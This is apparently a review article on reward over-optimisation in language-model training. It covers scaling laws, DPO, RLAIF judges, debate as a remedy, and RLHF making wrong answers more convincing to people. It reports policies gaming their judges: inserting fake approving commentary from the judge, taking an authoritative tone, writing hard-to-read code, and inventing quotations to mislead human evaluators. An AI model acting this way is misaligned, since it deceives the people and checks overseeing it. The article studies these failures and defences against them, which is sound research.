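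More comparisons also help, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives an average error of log 2, or 0.693, on the scale used in training, and after 2,000 comparisons the error was 0.686. New comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered the error only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues expected larger reward models to pass this threshold with noticeably less data, but the larger models did not. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. The threshold may be a quirk of this experiment.

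They also suspected, on weak evidence, that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether the low error came from the models' size or their training data. If so, a developer could use this error, which is quick to measure, to compare how much optimisation different reward models can withstand.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are small by the standards of 2026.

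### Distance in reinforcement learning and best-of-n

A peak at 4 nats does not set a limit for every kind of training, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n use up KL divergence at very different rates. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. The methods look far more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Even then, reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but it later reaches a higher peak.

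Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much reward any method could gain for a given KL divergence. Let λ be the price on KL divergence. If training finds the ideal policy for that price, then

gain in reward = λ × (KL divergence of new from old + KL divergence of old from new)

We can check the formula with the three-answer example. At strength 1, where λ is also 1, the mean score rises from 0.60 to 0.96. The two divergences are each about 0.18 nats and add up to the gain of 0.36. The formula holds for any distribution of scores. The straight line in d is exact for normally distributed scores, but only an upper limit for other scores without heavy tails.

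The ideal gain can also be estimated before any training, from about a thousand of the original policy's answers to each prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a summarisation task and a safety task, and compared the estimates with what real methods achieve. Best-of-n came close to the ideal for every n up to 10,000. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence. It also makes a low KL divergence less reassuring in best-of-n, because each nat adds more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

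Gao and colleagues, like most researchers at the time, calculated the KL divergence for best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives only an upper limit. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, and the reward model prefers the second. However many answers one draws, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.7 nats, but at n = 60,000 the formula gives 10 nats.

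The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. This usually holds for long explanations but often fails for short answers, such as a number or the name of a compound. The best-of-n curve is still usable, because its distances are just another way of writing n. But the 4 nats in the worked example may overstate how far the policy has moved, particularly on questions with few possible answers.

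### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the reweighting rule for the ideal policy, with a strength of 1/λ. Read backwards, the rule gives the score of an answer y to a prompt x:

score = λ × log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt

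The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. Developers can then use the policy as its own reward model, putting its probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusting them until the labellers' choices are as probable as possible.

The penalty weight λ still determines how far the policy moves. If labellers choose answer A over answer B seven times in ten, the best fit multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by (7/3) to the power 1/λ. This factor is about 5 for λ = 0.5 and about 4,800 for λ = 0.1.

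Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation still occurs when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of λ for each. They then used the language model GPT-4 to judge how often the new summaries were better than those in the dataset.

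For all three methods, allowing more KL divergence first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Where λ was low, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline began before the models had seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain it. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a different model and a dataset of general conversations.

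The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest declined least. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size that Gao and colleagues found, because in these methods the policy and the reward model are the same network. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models are harder to exploit in both studies.

The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results when GPT-4's win rate replaced the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

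Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't determine how much probability a policy gives to answers outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset contains two comparisons, one in which the first answer beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The best fit gives these two answers equal scores. A policy can achieve this by splitting its answers evenly between them, or by almost always giving the third answer, which no labeller has seen, as long as the first two remain equally rare. Real datasets cover a minute share of all possible answers, so training can shift probability to many answers outside them. In a small artificial environment where the researchers could track every possible sequence, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the dataset.

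Training statistics are not a useful guide to when optimisation has gone too far. Among models of the same size, those that predicted the preferred summary more accurately or had a lower training error did not write better summaries. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Developers who use these methods have to judge samples of the output during training, as they would with a separate reward model.

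### What ten times more data buys

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no tidy law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. The gain in gold reward that a policy can attain then grows roughly like

√(min(log M, K))

Useful optimisation is limited by either K, which restricts how far the policy can move, or the information in the comparisons, whichever is smaller. If K is too small, the policy can't move far enough to use that information, and if K is too large, the policy can move further than the comparisons can guide it.

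The proof uses a simplified model with a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of the answers is relevant. The original policy chooses among the relevant answers without knowing their rewards, so its gain is zero.

A policy that chooses blindly gets the average reward. For a policy at a KL divergence of K from it, a standard inequality limits the gain over that average to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The lowest of these limits is σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. With σ = 1, this is the same straight line as before, √2 × d.

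The other half concerns M. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons involve at most 2M, and the data contain no information about the rest. For a given prompt, about 2pM of the answers in the comparisons are relevant on average. Even with a perfect ranking of these, the policy could do no better than pick the best one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which is why the logarithm appears. Putting the halves together gives

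gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers takes about M comparisons, which is enough to rank them all. When M and K are large, picking the best relevant answer from this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Noisy labels change the constants for smaller datasets but not the general form.

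Suppose σ = 1 and 1 per cent of answers are relevant to a given prompt. The second column below is the KL divergence beyond which further movement cannot raise the limit.

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL divergence (nats) | Limit on the gain | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.87 | – |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.58 | 0.71 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 | 0.59 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.69 | 0.52 |

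Each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, so the benefit per comparison shrinks as the dataset grows. A developer would need about 700 million comparisons to double the limit from its value at 3,000.

This implies that K should grow in step with log(pM). In practice nobody knows p, and a tenfold error in p shifts the recommended KL divergence by 2.3 nats. The theorem also doesn't predict a decline. Its limit stays flat beyond the useful KL divergence because it describes the best possible use of the data. An actual reward model will give high scores to some bad answers, and continued optimisation will lead the policy to produce them.

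To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Their 1,000 training prompts came from conversations on a public site for comparing chatbots; about a third involved coding and 8 per cent mathematics. They made 300 comparisons for each prompt and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. They repeated this with the reweighting rule instead of best-of-n, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones.

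The results rule out fast growth in the peak gold reward as the number of comparisons, M, increases. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80 per cent for a curve in √M and 57 per cent for a straight line in M. Because the first curve fits so closely from 600 comparisons upwards, a threshold at 2,000 like the one in the older experiment is unlikely.

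The evidence for the square root is much weaker. A curve in plain log M accounted for 99.0 per cent of the variation in the same test, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root fitted the larger proxies better, and clearly so when the labels were clean. For a developer, the two curves differ mainly in long extrapolations. Each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount under log M, but about a tenth less than the previous one under √(log M).

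The experiment's design limits how far the law generalises. The researchers increased M by adding prompts while keeping the number of comparisons per prompt fixed, so the curve shows the benefit of covering more questions, not the benefit of asking more labellers about the same ones. They also used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model cannot do. They reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a policy, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning. It is also untested for human labels.

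### Gold is not truth

Gao and colleagues say the main limit of their work is that it measures only the modelling gap, so it cannot capture any difference between the labels and what people actually want. Such a difference arises when labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Their paper's example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. OpenAI's account of Goodhart's law also sets this issue aside.

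The same limit applies to the other two studies, because the gold reward of Aouad and colleagues is also a preference model and the win rates of Rafailov and colleagues are based on GPT-4's preferences. If the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, a developer knows when approval begins to fall, but the share of correct answers may have peaked at 1 nat or may still be rising.

The riddle about the holes illustrates the difference. The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored it 0.48 and the pothole 0.55. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would remove the decline from every curve in the experiment, but it would still score the pothole higher than the sponge.

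## What happens when the correct answer is known?

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers measure correctness directly instead of using a gold reward. They hide the answers from an imperfect judge, use its scores to train a model or select solutions, and count how many of the resulting solutions are correct.

### Selecting solutions with a weak classifier

The simplest test of over-optimisation against known answers does not train the policy. In one informal experiment, Zephyr, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, attempted problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The experimenter trained a classifier to distinguish reasoning that led to right answers from reasoning that led to wrong ones, then used it for best-of-n sampling on new problems and checked the final answer of each selected solution. As n grew, the share of correct answers often rose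 and then fell.

This classifier learned from about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with accurate labels, not from human preferences. There was therefore no judgement gap, so the modelling gap alone must have caused the decline. Accurate labels are not enough to make a reward safe to optimise, because the reward model may still fail to reproduce them on the answers it scores highest.

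A classifier that gave only a yes or a no could not have caused such a decline. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, α the share of wrong answers that the classifier accepts, and β the share of correct answers that it rejects. Among the accepted answers, the share that is correct is

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

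If 30 per cent of answers are correct, and the classifier accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, then 66 per cent of accepted answers are correct. Best-of-n returns an accepted answer whenever the n draws include one, so accuracy rises towards 66 per cent as n grows and then levels off. Accuracy can fall only if the score is graded, so that it can rank a few wrong answers above all the correct ones.

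The experimenter also built a reward to favour worse reasoning. It was the weak classifier's score minus a small multiple of a stronger model's score, so near-ties went to the solution that the stronger model scored lower. Correctness fell substantially before the weak classifier's score changed much. This case is artificial, since real reward models are rarely adversarial, but it shows how little a weak judge's score may reveal about a loss of correctness.

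### Training against a weaker judge

Training can teach a policy new ways to win approval, while selection can only pick from what the policy already writes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and were split evenly between training and validation.

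The policy reasoned in private, then wrote a visible solution that ended in a final answer. The judge read the problem and the visible solution, but not the reference answer, and voted eight times independently on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75. The judge did not change during training.

This design has no modelling gap, because the judge's verdict is the reward and no second model has to imitate it. It still has a judgement gap, with a language model in place of the hurried labeller. The judge got 67 per cent of the validation problems right when it solved them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers wanted the policy to overtake the judge, since developers may well use one generation of models to supervise a more capable one.

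With the judge alone, the reward kept rising. Accuracy on the validation problems reached a peak of 72.6 per cent and then declined. Meanwhile the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which Kenton and colleagues measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects FN correct answers and TN wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness.

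In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.61. After more training, the policy still gets 70 right, but the judge now accepts 68 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The reward has risen to 0.92 and the coefficient has fallen to 0.29, even though the judge itself has not changed.

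The researchers also trained the policy with a critic to assist the judge, and with an answer checker in the judge's place.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The first figure makes the judge look better than it is, because the researchers needed the reference answers to find the peak. A developer without those answers would see only a rising reward and would probably train past the peak.

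### What the policy learned

In the runs with the judge alone, the policy began to insert commentary written as if by the judge or by an opponent who had found no fault. About 90 per cent of its solutions did this by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The policy also adopted a very authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but its written evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

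One published example is about a secretary's in-tray. During the day a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of the pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders could the secretary type whatever is left after lunch?

The policy answered 128. Each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the policy assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 combinations gives the correct answer, 704. The policy then wrote approving remarks from an imaginary opponent and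 from the judge, and called the problem an "easy win". The judge found the reasoning sound and voted for 128.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a remedy. After the policy writes a solution, the same model writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both before voting. If the solution earns a reward of r, the critique earns 1 − r, so one role gains what the other loses. Training improves both roles at once, so the critic has a chance to keep up as the policy learns new ways to mislead the judge.

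In one example, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression. For one quantity, it used the lowest value that a necessary condition allowed, without checking that the quantity could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three. The judge worked through the point and rejected the solution. In another example, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge dismissed the objection.

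With a critic, the judge's scores stayed as closely correlated with correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The impersonations did not appear late in training, although the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Peak accuracy was higher, closing about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer checker. The peak took longer to reach, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

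The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. Giving nearly every solution a low reward leaves the solver little to learn from. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the contest balanced, but it also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error at length. They think that without some such restriction, the critic would probably hack the judge by default.

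Rewards influenced the models more than instructions did. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but doing so helps the solver win, and by late in training the critic rarely did it. In a separate test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose, but training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critic. The arguments were often bad. Critics fabricated quotations from the solutions, and solvers replied with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge still did better with these exchanges than without them,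 and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

Part of the difficulty seems to be persuading the judge. A critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when trained on true labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

The evidence for the higher peak is moderate, since it comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with the answer checker. The reported 99.87 per cent probability that the critic raises the peak is too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Accuracy also lasts longer with a critic, which matters more in practice than a gain of two points. In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect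 that easier problems and a limit on the policy's private reasoning explain the difference.

### Asking which answer is better

In all these runs the judge decided whether a single answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues also tried the comparison used in RLHF, where the judge decides which of two answers is better. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy hacked this reward faster than it hacked correctness judgements, even with the number of judgements matched. They had hoped that a correct solution would expose the error in a wrong one beside it, but the judge was choosing partly on grounds other than correctness.

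Training on preferences may drift away from correctness partly because many comparisons are between two solutions that are both right or both wrong. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, at least 58 per cent of pairs drawn for the same problem are of this kind. A judge assessing correctness can accept both or reject both, but a judge comparing them has to pick one and is likely to choose based on presentation.

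This experiment was preliminary, had no separate validation problems and used a model as the judge. But it directly compared the two kinds of reward on correctness, and the preference reward did worse.

### Rising approval, flat accuracy

A policy can hack its judge without becoming less accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model wrote answers, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Zhou used an answer format that suppressed reasoning, to keep accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy went from 21 to 20 per cent.

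The size of this gap has a simple limit. If A is accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − A = (1 − A) × F − A × M

F cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − A, the share of questions the policy gets wrong. A policy that is right 20 per cent of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and here the gap reached 74. A model of the same size that reasoned step by step on a related set of problems started at 84 per cent accuracy, and its gap after training was only 9 points. The same judge can therefore be fairly harmless on easy questions and very misleading on hard ones.

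Judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which were not used in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers once training was complete. A panel that required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model to agree still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. The wrong answers that the original judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before, so a bias towards length does not explain the result.

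Zhou reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72 to 1.2 per cent by making it commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer. An earlier prompt that only told the judge to recompute the solution had failed. Answering independently works because a judge that compares final answers accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. The method is less effective on problems that the judge often gets wrong.

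To confirm the cause, Zhou ran the same training with a reward for matching the known answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a sharper failure in a model that graded its own solutions by answering questions about them. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped steeply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that led the grader to answer "Yes". Giving the grader the true answer for just 1 per cent of prompts prevented the collapse.

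### When the reward is agreement

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on physics, chemistry and biology problems without any judge. For each problem, they sampled 16 answers from the current policy, used the most common final answer as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it.

Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846 it answered 0 to every problem. Asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel with friction, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the other answers were also 0.

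This reward measures agreement rather than human preference. Nobody read the solutions, and a labeller who had would be unlikely to prefer an answer of zero grams of sugar, so the collapse is not evidence about plausible wrong answers. It does show that a policy can lose its scientific accuracy while still writing out correct science, if the reward depends on something other than accuracy.

Models with extra mathematical training avoided this failure and improved under majority voting in both mathematics and science. Rahman and colleagues also tested label errors by replacing some correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30 per cent of the labels made little difference in most settings. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with 70 per cent of the labels wrong, although Llama models' performance suffered at 50 per cent.

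Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, may help explain why scattered errors do less harm than systematic ones. They trained a model on factual questions and found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that one question, but errors that followed a pattern spread much further. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained model then declined to name 98 per cent of such capitals in new questions. When the researchers blocked the reply "I don't know", the model got 94 per cent right, so it had not forgotten them.

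In the same study, rewarding the answer that most of the *untrained* model's samples gave worked as well as using an answer key and caused no such refusals. That target stayed fixed during training. In the science experiment, the target was the majority vote among the policy's own answers, so the policy could earn full reward by making them all the same. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the contrast suggests that agreement is a safer reward when the policy cannot change the target.

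### Can a benchmark predict over-optimisation?

Developers often choose a reward model by how reliably it scores correct answers above incorrect ones on a fixed benchmark. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested whether benchmark results predict what happens under optimisation. They used each of 14 openly available reward models to select among up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems.

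For every reward model, they fitted the best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), once to the proxy reward and once to accuracy. They defined the degree of over-optimisation, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. It is zero if the proxy reward tracks accuracy perfectly. The name is a little misleading, because γ also grows when the proxy rises faster than accuracy, even if accuracy never falls. Still, reward models with a lower γ produced more accurate results, both in best-of-64 selection and in reinforcement learning.

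Measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 solutions, so a small benchmark that predicts γ would be useful. Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs using two policies. The last two columns of the table give r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark results account for.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | r², Mistral policy | r², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
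| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the first row, which comes from the widely used benchmark RewardBench, predicted almost nothing. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 407 for machine-written ones, and its incorrect answers tend to be long. A reward model could therefore do well on this test by preferring short answers, without assessing the mathematics. That preference would not help it choose between two machine-written solutions of similar length, as it must during training.

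A good test pair should therefore differ in correctness and as little else as possible. For the spring question, the test would pair answer A with a copy that has the sign corrected. A reward model may score A above B because of A's headings, but the corrected copy has the same headings, so they cannot affect that comparison. The wrong answers should also come from many models, because a reward model will have to score many kinds of mistake. A test that took its wrong answers from a single model gave less stable results than one that drew on many.

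Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for performance after reinforcement learning, whereas another exceeded 0.83 for performance. They compare this to Goodhart's law. The reinforcement learning tests used at most ten reward models, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

### From mathematics to open-ended science

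The basic failure should transfer to scientific questions that have no answer key, because it requires only a judge with systematic errors and a policy that can learn to exploit them. The tricks may transfer too. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the policy hacked the judge faster, and its rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than its rewards from the answer checker. They infer that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, since the same weaknesses may be exploitable on every question while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a solution can impersonate its own judge in any subject. Training on a few scientific prompts with an exploitable judge might therefore affect answers to many others.

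The peak accuracies do not apply to other settings, because they depend on the problems, the models and the judge. A lower starting accuracy leaves more room for approval to exceed correctness, so difficult research questions may be more prone to over-optimisation than contest problems, but none of these experiments tested such questions.

Correctness is also harder to define outside such problems. These experiments count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. In science the reader often wants the reasoning, as when a researcher asks for a likely mechanism or a study design. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers among the cases without an exact checker, and argues that rewards should express a probability, so that about 80 per cent of the answers that score 0.8 are correct, even as the policy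 changes. Checking this would still require someone to establish which answers are correct.

It is uncertain whether the remedies would work as well. A critic can sometimes expose an algebraic error in a few dozen words, but an objection to the choice of control group may need a long explanation and still not settle the matter. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasion from sound reasoning when there is no clear-cut deduction. Zhou's independent judge compares one final answer with another. Explanations may be harder to compare, because two good explanations of the same result may have almost no sentences in common.

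Every judge in these experiments was also a program. People would probably notice a solution that contains its own favourable review, but they may be persuaded by other things that a language model would ignore.

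## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing to people?

Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test with human judges in 2024. They trained models with RLHF on tasks with known correct answers, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training. People accepted many more wrong answers from the models after training. But another team later re-ran part of the experiment and found faults in the training that limit what the result shows about ordinary RLHF.

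### Reading and programming against the clock

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer, and the other was the most tempting wrong one. The judges were 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage alongside the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

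In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for its problem, which had 34 tests on average. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

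The researchers used three rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from a model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier experiment. The other came from a more general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. They chose two because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

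| Setting | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

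The judges kept trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of the judges in the two reading settings, and for nine of the ten in programming, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

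The trained models argued better for wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence looked more relevant. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. A judge accepted the answer because of them.

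The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the official tests but passed every test the judge wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58 per cent of the official tests, but the judge found the error because the code was clearly structured.

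Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it did with training on approval. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the main result, which depends on what the reward measured.

### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward as a first step towards extending it. As in the original experiment, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained model also chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

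They traced this to the code. To fit the model's memory, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In about 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no passage. An appendix to the original paper omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's, so readers had little reason to notice that the reward model was missing the passage.

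Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. This required replacing the Llama 2 policy with Llama 3.1, which could handle longer texts. They also made the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50 per cent.

In a further run, the researchers kept the new policy and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large improvement depended on the passage. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original run, so the new policy or the new instructions had already removed the decline. This comparison does not support Chandna and colleagues' claim that the original reward hacking was due entirely to the missing text.

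The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody has shown how judges would respond to a model trained with the full passage. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, although that reward model had not been given the passages either. For the programming task, they only inspected the code and data. That code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

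The same post includes a reply from the original team, who say the limits were deliberate. They argue that people with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the article imitates them realistically. They add that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories can. They never instructed or trained the model to deceive, and they still regard its misleading behaviour as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. One reader commented that the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice, and that later papers cited it on that basis.

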